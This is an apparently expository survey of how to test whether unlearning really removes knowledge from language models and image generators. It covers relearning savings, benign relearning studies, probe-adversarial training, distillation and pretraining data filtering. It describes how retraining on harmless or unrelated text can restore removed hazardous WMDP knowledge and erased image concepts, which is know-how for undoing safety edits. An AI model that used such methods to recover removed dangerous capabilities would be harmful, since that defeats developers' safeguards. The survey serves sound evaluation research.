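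The direction carries much less information than the starting noise in an inversion study. It is the same for every scene and position, so it can indicate a cat but not where the ears go. If a complete cat appears in the right street, the edited model must have supplied its shape and pose. The results for ESD-x and UCE are consistent with this, because both edit only the cross-attention layers, and the direction may replace the signal those layers no longer deliver. Cats and fire hydrants were much harder to bring back in the ESD-u checkpoint, which has changes only in the other layers.

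However, some of the successes showed cat fur without a cat, and under four of the methods the restored bicycles were repeated frames that took the place of the person in the prompt. A direction applied at every position could produce such textures fairly directly, without relying much on what the model knows about whole objects.

The 76% for cats after UCE is also too high. Each figure in the table is the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene, and the researchers had seen test results before they settled parts of the method. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new pictures, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, against none of 48 for the random control, which is less than the 20-point margin they had set. Human raters were more generous, judging that 10 of 20 pictures in one sample showed a recognizable cat in the right scene, against 1 of 20 controls. On FLUX,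 a newer generator, the score for one breed of dog was 11 of 48 against 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

A failure to recover the concept is no more conclusive than a success. When Shi and colleagues added the whole average difference between hidden states with and without the concept, instead of a few selected features, they recovered the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. The average success rate rose from 24% to 37% for styles but fell from 68% to 20% for objects. Styles may be spread over more features than the main test uses. For cats, features chosen by a different published rule worked in 21 of 48 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for those chosen by Shi and colleagues' rule.

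The random controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would produce a cat. Directions for the wrong concept also did little, with an average success rate of 4%. Neither control shows how much information about cats the edited model retained, because the successful direction comes from the original model and carries such information itself. It can produce the concept even when the prompt describes something else. Shi and colleagues concede this and leave open how much information remains after erasure. They suggest that the edit may have only weakened the concept, that the direction may bypass the blocked path, or that the model may build the concept from the supplied direction.

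### Giving the same cue to a model that never learned

Comparing an edited model with one that never learned the concept would help to separate these explanations. Cho and colleagues' models never learned Van Gogh's style, so they could serve as the reference for that style. A tester could give both kinds of model the same masked *Starry Night*, half-finished Van Gogh or starting noise found with TINA+. If the reference models did equally well, the cue and general skill would be enough to explain the edited model's success.

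If no reference model is available, unfamiliar items can again serve as the baseline. For an inversion test, these could be strangers' faces or newly designed logos.

SAE-Audit needs a different setup, because two separately trained networks rarely represent a concept with the same direction. The tester could teach a generator an invented object and keep a copy from before that training. The two copies would share most of their weights, so a direction taken from the trained copy would probably still be meaningful in the earlier one. If adding that direction made the earlier copy draw the object, the tester would have supplied the concept.

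## Relearning tests: how quickly the removed material comes back

A relearning test briefly retrains the model, changing its weights, so it can bring out knowledge that no longer shows in the outputs or hidden states. The retraining can also teach the model something it didn't know, and most of the disagreement over these tests is about how to tell recovered knowledge from new knowledge.

### Savings

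Relearning tests come from psychology. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and found that relearning an old list took less time than learning it the first time, even when he could recall little of it. Psychologists call the difference savings. Nelson (1978), in *Detecting Small Amounts of Information in Memory*, reported savings for items that people could no longer recognize. So, at least in people, failing a recognition test doesn't show that no memory remains.

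Hinton and Plaut described a related effect in neural networks in 1987. They taught a network a set of associations and then disrupted them by teaching it new ones. Rehearsing just a few of the old associations restored the others. Golatkar and colleagues were among the first to use relearning time to check unlearned networks, in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019).

For an unlearned model, the formula is

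savings = 1 − (steps the unlearned model needs) / (steps the reference model needs)

Suppose a reference model needs 200 training steps to answer 90% of the questions about the removed material, and the unlearned model needs 40. The savings are 1 − 40/200, or 80%. Both models have to train on the same examples with the same settings and reach the same target.

The 40 steps are informative only when compared with the 200. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) calls the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning time. Rupa and Andy's step counts for their secret number have this problem.

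Savings can also be negative. If the unlearned model needs 260 steps, the formula gives −30%. The model can't know less about the material than one that never learned it, so the edit has probably damaged the model or made it harder to train. Some unlearning methods aim to make models harder to train, and Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time is a poor test of those methods.

How much of the removed material comes back also depends on the retraining data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares retraining on the forget set, on the retain set and on both. Retraining on both recovered the most material for every unlearning method. A model could seem robust when retrained on the retain set alone but recover most of the removed material once the forget set was added. With enough retraining, the material came back for every method, but this is little evidence that the models had still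 stored it, since a reference model would also learn the forget set if trained on it for long enough.

### Training on some removed facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining leaves out. One of their datasets consists of major events of the 20th century and the years in which they happened. The test has three steps:

1. Unlearn all the facts.
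2. Retrain the model on four fifths of them.
3. Ask about the remaining fifth.

If the facts are independent, learning when one event happened doesn't help the model date another, so correct answers in the third step must come from knowledge the model already had. The retraining can still help the model use that knowledge. If an edit suppresses all the facts in a similar way, undoing the suppression for some of them should undo it for the rest, much as rehearsing a few associations restored the others in Hinton and Plaut's work.

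The design follows from a strict definition of removal. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after successful unlearning of that fact should not be predictably different. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is how much information each gives about the other. The definition is meant for facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge.

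Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with about 630 facts for retraining and 157 for testing in each dataset. They used gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, and set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. For facts the model learned in its original training, retraining brought accuracy on the test facts back to at least 88% of the original model's.

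That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it divides one raw score by another without accounting for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions after the same retraining. A model that only guesses would score 25%, which would count as a 36% recovery. An 88% recovery means a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

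Even the score expected from guessing may be too low a floor, because retraining on multiple-choice questions can teach the model to spot clues in the options. After training of that kind, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 39% on MMLU without seeing the questions. With 39% as the floor, the recovery in the example would be 73%. Most of the knowledge would still have survived the edit, but the model may have regained only the ability to recognize right answers, not to produce them.

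The same study found that unlearning looked more robust for facts the researchers had added in a late round of training, such as randomly generated birthdays. Benchmarks like TOFU, which also add their facts late, may therefore make a method look better than it would on knowledge from the original training.

A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence than a success, because the test relies on the edit having suppressed the facts through a shared mechanism. An edit that hid each fact separately could pass the test with every fact still stored.

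### Relearning from harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked how little the retraining data has to contain to bring back the removed material. They call their approach benign relearning because it retrains the model on text that is harmless or at least doesn't include the answers.

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. One of them had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". They then retrained it on questions and answers that mentioned only the first book, and it produced "Le Petit Sultan" again. Nobody could guess the second title from the first, so the model must have kept it.

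Across all the authors, retraining worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. Heavier unlearning may have removed more of the titles, or it may have done more damage to the model. The success rate also fell when retraining went beyond 40 steps.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model could repeat a text word for word. They trained Llama 2 on an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel until the model had memorized it, used unlearning to remove the excerpt, and then retrained the model on general facts about three of the characters. They gave it the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and scored how much its continuations overlapped with the real ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

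| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| KL Min | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The model had scored 0.84 before unlearning. A list of facts about Harry Potter can't supply forty words of a particular passage, so this result is some of the best evidence that unlearned text can stay in the weights. It doesn't show when the model learned the text, because Llama 2 may have seen such a famous novel before Hu and colleagues trained it on the excerpt.

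Another test used 70 WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, without their answer options. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.9 before unlearning and between 1.1 and 2.2 after unlearning with each of five methods. Retraining on general background text, which contained no direct answers to the test questions, raised the scores to between 5.0 and 6.2. Three of the retrained models scored higher than the original, so the ratings probably reflect how readily a model answers as well as what it knows.

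Hu and colleagues found that retraining a model after unlearning with RMU easily restored its multiple-choice accuracy, but they could not effectively get it to complete sentences again. Relearning can therefore restore a model's ability to recognize the removed material without restoring its ability to produce it, and a test that uses only multiple choice would miss this difference.

A smaller experiment suggests why retraining on harmless text can bring back removed material. The researchers trained Llama 2 on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" again in every test. It did so 97% of the time with five repetitions, 23% with three, and never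 with one. The one-repetition case serves as a control, showing that the retraining alone doesn't teach the model to write "Mark". The unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between them.

### Topic or sentence structure

These results suggest that training on text about the same topic helps bring back the removed material. Results from BLUR, a later benchmark, support this, since more relevant text led to more recovery. Yoon, Hong and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026) that sentence structure matters more than topic.

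Yoon and colleagues first point out that BLUR retrained each model for one pass through the data, but the relevant datasets were not the same size as the irrelevant ones, so some models trained for more steps than others. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the characters. Taking the best of several scores exaggerates every recovery somewhat, but filler text can't have taught the model anything about Harry Potter.

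They then compared topic and structure directly. They had Llama 2 unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that ask for an author's full name, such as the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained similar full-name questions about different authors.

Retraining on the second set, the questions about other authors, restored more of the names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it brought the names back within a few steps, while retraining on questions about the same authors recovered none of them, however long it went on.

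This result is striking because the first set contained the missing names. For example, one of its questions is where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the test question is who was born there. The model trained on his name still couldn't give it, whereas a model trained only on other people's names could. The names must have come from the weights, as in Deeb and Roger's design, since exact matches on invented full names are very unlikely to happen by chance.

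Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to the wording of the answers. TOFU's answers repeat stock phrases like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning lowered the probability of these phrases by a larger factor than the probability of the names. Retraining on answers with the same phrases restores the phrases, and the model then completes them with the name.

The cause may be broader than sentence structure, though. The two sets of name questions share both their wording and the kind of fact they ask for. A set that asked for names in quite different words, or for birthplaces in nearly the same words, would help separate the effect of wording from the effect of the kind of fact.

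When the researchers made the model unlearn differently worded versions of each question, the same retraining no longer brought the names back. But they retrained only on the original style of question, so retraining on a mixture of styles might still bring them back.

### What the retraining teaches

The main objection to relearning tests, raised by Feng and colleagues, is that some may teach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect. Training on the forget set can obviously do this. The held-out design can have the same problem, because Phi-1.5 got better at TOFU questions left out of its training without ever having known the answers. If it had been an unlearned model, a tester might have taken the improvement for recovered memory.

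This is a serious problem for multiple choice, because a model can learn that the longest option is often right. It is a smaller problem for tests like those with the book titles and full names, since no such trick produces "Le Petit Sultan". Deeb and Roger require that the retraining not help a model that never learned any of the facts, and they checked this for their random birthdays. They had no such model for facts from the original training, so they had to choose questions that seemed independent. They also removed overlapping questions from WMDP.

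Feng and colleagues also measure how much information a test could add. A string of 100 tokens placed before the question can hold about 1,500 bits. They estimate that encoding the right answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 biology questions in WMDP takes about 1,430 bits, so an optimized string could in principle contain the answers it seems to recover. Retraining changes billions of weights, which can hold far more information.

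Besides capacity, relearning requires a source for the answers. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and others that retrained an RMU model on just five examples from the retain set. Its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, and they are very few from which to learn the clues in the answer options, so nearly all of the recovered accuracy probably came from what was already in the model.

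Recovery also depends on the format of the retraining data. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with full texts, then retrained each on both formats. Retraining usually needed fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning. The number of steps to recovery therefore depends partly on how well the tester guessed the developer's unlearning method.

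As with the optimized strings, the results depended on how the researchers scored answers. Retraining mostly restored the original accuracy when they scored answer letters, but not when they scored the answers' full text, especially for models edited with NPO. A model may have relearned how to pick letters before it relearned anything else.

They recommend that testers limit how much information a test may add and report results in several formats. They acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure the information in a round of retraining. Giving the same retraining to a reference model is simpler and directly measures what the retraining teaches.

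### Repairing a damaged model

Ataee and Triantafillou (September 2026) showed in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* how damage can distort a relearning test in both directions. TRIAGE is a framework for examining how an edit changes a model's weights. It estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on a text are to each weight, before and after the edit, and compares the change across three kinds of text: the forget set, related material the model should keep, and general text.

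The researchers then retrained the edited models on 50 documents from WMDP's forget set, for about 60 steps. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on biology questions and on general knowledge. DPO is an older preference-training method that NPO adapts. The ATU method barely changed the model in this experiment.

| Method | Biology, before retraining | Biology, after | General, before | General, after |
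|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

The original model scored 69.8% in biology and 65.7% in general knowledge.

The general scores show that the model had collapsed after gradient ascent and could hardly answer questions about anything. Its failure to relearn is therefore a sign of damage, though the biology columns alone might suggest that the knowledge had been removed for good. Ataee and Triantafillou classify the edit as globally destructive.

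RMU's general score, by contrast, didn't change, so the retraining can't have worked by repairing broad damage, yet its biology score returned almost to its original level. Fifty documents are unlikely to have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions. The ATU model gained less than a point from the same documents, but it already had most of the knowledge they could have supplied, so its result doesn't show how much they would teach a model without that knowledge.

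Ataee and Triantafillou report that edits that caused larger changes in the weights' sensitivity to the forget set also led to larger recoveries, with a rank correlation of 0.65 over eleven models. However, they measure recovery in percentage points, so a model that lost little accuracy can only show a small recovery. This is why DPO's recovery was small. All five methods that changed the model without wrecking it recovered about 95% or more of the accuracy lost in biology and cybersecurity combined. The correlation may therefore mostly show that edits that change the model more also lower its score more.

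Damage can also make relearning look better than it should. Gradient ascent had wrecked Zephyr-7B as well, but there the retraining worked:

| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.6% | 60.4% |
| After gradient ascent | 24.5% | 26.3% |
| After retraining | 41.0% | 54.5% |

The retraining seems to have repaired the model's basic ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so the 16.5-point rise in its score on hazardous topics may not mean that the removed knowledge came back. Its general knowledge score rose by 28 points, although the retraining used only documents from the forget set. The model regained 83% of its lost general accuracy and 55% of its lost accuracy on the removed topics.

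A repaired model can use any hazardous knowledge that survived, so some of the 16.5 points may come from facts that gradient ascent never removed. The test can't separate those points from points gained through better general reasoning. The effect of the repair was also hard to predict. Gradient difference had left Zephyr with almost the same scores as gradient ascent had, but the same retraining recovered only 0.3 points on the removed topics.

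### Whether the savings belong to the fact

A model could relearn a fact faster because it is familiar with the name in the question, the possible answers or the format, even if it doesn't remember the fact itself. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, October 2026) separates these possible causes using invented facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium.

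Zhou gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, one of three histories for each fact:

- The learned history states that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- The control history mentions Myrorak and zoridium equally often but never connects them.
- The wrong history states that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Across the copies of the model, each fact took every role, so differences in difficulty between facts cancel out. Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones, retrained them on one fact at a time, and tracked how strongly they favored the right answer over seven alternatives.

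The models with the learned history improved faster than the control models. Over the first 16 steps, their odds of giving the right answer grew about 19% more on average, and the advantage held with all three random seeds. The wrong history gave no clear advantage over the control, so practice with questions about Myrorak's element was apparently not enough to speed up relearning, and the models with the learned history had apparently kept something about the connection itself. However, Zhou notes that a competing answer can slow relearning, which may have masked a small benefit from practice in the models with the wrong history.

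Earlier learning saved only about 0.7 of a training step, or 18% of the roughly four steps needed to learn facts the model had never seen. Some of that saving came from incomplete forgetting, because models that had learned the facts before still gave the right answer slightly higher odds when retraining began. The comparison of odds subtracts each model's starting point, and the advantage also remained after two statistical adjustments for it.

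Zhou tried to make the model forget the facts completely by overwriting them at a higher learning rate. This nearly closed the gap between the training histories, but only by ruining the model, so the experiment can't show how much training is saved in relearning a fact after a working model has lost all visible trace of it.

No unlearning took place here, so the 18% is a baseline for ordinary forgetting, as are Davidson and colleagues' results on recognition. An unlearning method that left lower savings on similar facts in a similar model would be an achievement, provided the model could still learn new facts at the usual speed.

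### Telling memory from general ability

Given that condition, any tester can add a control by teaching the unlearned model both the removed facts and facts of the same kind that it has never seen. The table uses invented numbers of training steps to compare three unlearned models with a reference model.

| Model | Removed facts | New facts | Savings against the reference | Savings against new facts |
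|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 200 | 200 | – | 0% |
| A | 40 | 190 | 80% | 79% |
| B | 40 | 45 | 80% | 11% |
| C | 150 | 600 | 25% | 75% |

Models A and B have the same savings by the usual formula, but only A has much memory of the removed facts. B learns everything quickly, which could happen if the unlearning had already trained it on the same question format. Model C is damaged and learns slowly, so comparing it with the reference model hides most of its savings, but it still learns the removed facts four times as fast as new ones.

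The two sets of facts have to be equally hard to learn. The tester can check this with the reference model, which here needs 200 steps for both. Without a reference model, the tester can invent all the facts, teach the model a random half of them, and then apply unlearning to that half.

Savings show that something useful remains, but savings of 80% don't necessarily mean that the model kept 80% of the information, because a small change in the weights may be enough to start the training in the right direction. The evidence that the model still stores the information is much stronger if it produces an answer that wasn't in the retraining data, that it couldn't have guessed, and that a reference model doesn't produce after the same retraining. The recovered book titles and full names easily meet the first two conditions, and a reference model would have almost no chance of producing them.

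Rapid relearning of the forget set itself can still matter in practice. A company that releases a model's weights may want to know how easily someone could make the model useful again on a dangerous topic, whether because it retained the removed knowledge or because it learns new material quickly. Retained knowledge is worse, because then the person doesn't need to have the dangerous material.

### Image generators

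With image generators, it is harder to tell whether a model retained a concept or quickly learned it again. People routinely fine-tune Stable Diffusion to draw their own dog from a handful of photographs, even though that dog wasn't in the original training data. *Erased or Dormant?* restores erased concepts with light fine-tuning, but the speed alone doesn't show that the edited model had retained them. The images used for retraining show what the concept looks like, and a capable generator may need little more.

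How much a model has to relearn depends on the kind of concept. An ordinary image generator can already draw dogs, so it needs only a few details to draw a particular new dog. Churches are a category, with many shapes, materials and settings. If an edited model retrained on five photographs of village churches also starts to draw cathedrals and chapels, most of that variety must come from elsewhere in the model. It could come from what the model originally learned about churches, or from what it learned about castles and town halls, which a reference model would have learned too.

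Edits like ESD-x and UCE change only the cross-attention layers, so retraining may only need to reconnect the word "church" with visual knowledge that the edit never touched. A tester could check this by also teaching the edited model to draw churches for a made-up word. If the model takes equally long to learn both words, the old link between "church" and the image is probably gone. The visual knowledge may have survived either way, and comparing how quickly the edited model and a reference model learn the made-up word would help to show whether it has.

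Deeb and Roger's design would also work for image models. A tester could erase the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh from a model trained on their pictures, retrain it on Monet and Picasso only, and then prompt it for a Van Gogh. The tester would retrain Cho and colleagues' reference models in the same way. If the edited model produced recognizable Van Goghs while the reference models kept producing their consistent wrong style, the difference would have to come from the earlier training on Van Gogh's pictures.

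The tester would also need to request pictures of other subjects. Yong and colleagues' SCRUB network seemed to relearn airplanes by calling everything an airplane. Similarly, a generator retrained on churches could begin to put a steeple in every scene, and a detector run only on the pictures made for "church" would register a full recovery.

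## Removing recognition as well: methods, costs and whether it is wanted

An edit that only blocks the output can leave a model able to recognize the targeted material, or to relearn it within a few training steps. Some newer methods try to remove the information itself, either by training the model until probes can no longer detect it or by starting again with weights that never held it.

### Training against probes

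PARS, the unlearning method of Reisizadeh and colleagues, pits the model against the same kind of decoder that exposed the leaks in its hidden states:

1. Attach a decoder to each of several layers. In Llama 2 7B these are layers 24, 26, 28 and 30.
2. Train the decoders to predict the forget-set text from the hidden states as well as they can.
3. Change the model so that the decoders do worse, while NPO makes the forget-set answers less likely and ordinary training preserves the retain set.
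4. Refit the decoders to the changed model and continue.

In symbols, the model minimizes

L_f + α·L_r − (β/n)·L_p

where L_f and L_r are the usual losses for the forget set and the retain set, L_p is the total loss of the best decoders for the current model, n is the number of layers with a decoder, and α and β are weights. The minus sign rewards the model when the decoders fail.

Decoders need time to adapt, so the model could also win by moving the information into a form that the current decoders can't read.

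The table compares PARS with plain NPO. Relearning here means 75 training steps on a small part of the forget set.

| Score | Before unlearning | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, removed authors | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| the same, within 64 tries | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| the same, after relearning | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| TOFU, retained authors | 30.9 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| MUSE, repeating removed articles | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
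| the same, after relearning | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE, questions on removed articles | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| the same, after relearning | – | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE, questions on retained articles | 55.2 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

On TOFU, PARS halves the original score, but sampling 64 answers per question still produces a correct one about three quarters of the time. After relearning, PARS does no better than NPO.

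The results on MUSE are more impressive. After relearning, the PARS model repeats much less of the removed articles than the NPO model, and less than the SAM model, which scored 41.3. The paper reports improvements over SAM of 61% for repeating text and 19% for answering questions, but the scores in its table give 35% and 10%.

PARS reduces the model's usefulness little more than NPO does. On MUSE, both lower the score on the retained articles by about 13 points. PARS adds about two hours to training, doubling or tripling its length, and needs 15% to 50% more memory.

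One result suggests that PARS makes the forget set too unfamiliar to the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure familiarity by calculating how many standard deviations each token's log-probability is above or below the model's average. They then average this over the least likely 40% of tokens. The original model scored −1.8, the other edited models between −3.1 and −6.3, and the PARS model −104.6. The paper treats lower scores as better, but these biographies should be only somewhat unfamiliar to a model that had never seen them. An attacker could use a score this low to identify exactly which text someone had removed.

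The probe evidence for PARS is weak because PARS trains against the same kind of probe used to evaluate it. In the example about Elton John's stag party, a decoder at layer 28 could no longer produce 2005 and output "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead. But layer 28 is one of the layers PARS targets, so a fairer test would use other layers and other kinds of probe. The relearning results on MUSE are better evidence because PARS didn't train against relearning.

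*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) targets relearning more directly. Its measure adds up how far the model's error on the forget set stays above its final level during retraining. To increase it, Tran and Woo combine gradient ascent with a small step toward random weights at every update. But making relearning as slow as possible is a questionable goal, because an edited model that learns the material much more slowly than a reference model is probably damaged.

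### Starting again with new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why changing an existing model's outputs may never be enough. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model on both Korean and English text until their outputs were almost identical.

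When the researchers retrained the bilingual model and the reference model on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the reference model. The results were similar when the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. Recognition questions test only a model's outputs, so the answers could hardly have distinguished the bilingual model from one that had never learned Korean.

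One solution is to apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model with random initial weights to copy the edited model's outputs. This second step is called distillation. The new model has no obvious way to pick up information that never reaches those outputs. In some tests, the new models relearned the removed skill almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

Distillation also copies any knowledge that the outputs still reveal. If the edited model can pick the right answer from four options, the new model will probably learn to do so too. The result therefore depends on how well the first edit worked. In the arithmetic test, distillation worked less well after RMU, which had left 6.8% accuracy on the removed skill, than after MaxEnt, which had left 1.3%. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. To copy that behavior,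 the new model has to detect when a text is in Korean, but it doesn't have to learn the language.

Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights with

(1 − α)·(edited weights) + α·β·(random noise)

and then trains the result to copy the edited model. A higher α makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

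The results for hazardous knowledge are less convincing. UNDO with α at 0.25 made Gemma-2-2B slower to relearn WMDP material, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

### Filtering the data before training

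The most direct way to keep a model from knowing something is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, while a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless ones in the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

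The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas earlier defenses had failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an edit that diverts hidden states on dangerous text much as RMU does.

These models also show how well a model that has seen little of the material can recognize it. They picked the right answers to multiple-choice questions more often than the models edited with circuit breaking. The filter may have missed some documents, but knowledge of general biology and clues in the options can also raise a score. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right on the original WMDP biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues used a version without the questions that other models could answer from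 the options alone.

The researchers also optimized small changes to the hidden states on 32 questions. This made the filtered models surprisingly good at multiple-choice questions, but not at a test that scored each answer separately. They suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

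With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effective loss of computing power grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so they had lost recognition as well as production.

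Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a deletion request that arrives afterward. It also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues preceded each question with a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract.

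### Damage to neighboring concepts

Removing a concept more deeply is likely to affect other concepts that share its features. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, try to measure this overlap in image generators. They record a hidden state for each of many prompts about a target concept, such as a horse, and about related concepts. Their overlap score, κ, is the fraction of the target's states that lie close to a state of some related concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it is 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

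From this they derive a minimum for the side effects of an edit. Suppose that the edited model draws a horse with probability of at most ε whatever the prompt, and that moving a hidden state by one unit changes this probability by at most L. The states that used to produce horses then have to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Since a share κ of them overlaps with other concepts, the average movement γ for the other concepts satisfies

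γ ≥ κ·(1 − ε)/L

For equally thorough edits and the same L, the minimum for dogs is 3.3 times the minimum for castles.

The formula proves less than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that an edit can't change the hidden states for "horse" without also changing nearby states for "donkey", but an edit that responds to the word itself might do so. It also counts a change in hidden states as damage, but a generator retrained without horses could have completely different hidden states and still draw good donkeys.

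Wang and colleagues tested thirteen existing methods on five targets. The table shows four of the methods. Its last two columns give the share of the original model's success that remained. Indirect prompts describe a typical setting, such as a jockey at a racetrack, without naming the target.

| Method | Target drawn when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
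|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| RECE | 0.6% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

None of the thirteen methods suppressed the named target more than 90% of the time while keeping more than 80% of the related concepts. Lu and colleagues' tests with partial pictures showed a similar trade-off.

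With STEREO, the share of related concepts that survived fell steadily as the overlap rose, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs. The related concepts for dogs include puppies and labradors, and those for horses include mares and foals. A model that can still draw labradors can still draw dogs, so much of this loss is what a thorough edit should cause. STEREO also spoiled donkeys, which is a better example of real damage. Across five more targets and four methods, the surviving share fell only from 65% to 59% as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

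### Which connected facts leak

In language models, how connections between facts affect unlearning depends on the unlearning method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built networks of names that appear together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They scored each question higher the more names it contained and the closer those names were to central figures. Then they tested four models before and after unlearning.

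Before unlearning, the models did better on questions with higher scores, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After WHP, which trains a model to replace the original answers with generic ones, the correlation was weaker but positive (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the retain set, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share many weights with other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

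To test whether the connections cause the difference, they reworded questions to name more or fewer connected people and things while asking for the same fact. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after rewording.

| Change to the question | WHP | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| More connected names | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Fewer connected names | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent comes closer to real erasure. But removing some names from a question raised accuracy from 37% to 62%, so the models must still have had many of the answers. Names from the forget set may instead trigger a block, with more names triggering it more strongly. Under WHP, extra names could simply be better cues. The test changes the wording of a question, so it can't show how deeply a fact is embedded in the weights.

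### Whether recognition should go

Removing all recognition would cause problems for developers who want a model to refuse dangerous requests or screen out abusive material. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The researchers who did the filtering suspect that a model has to understand harmful behavior to resist it.

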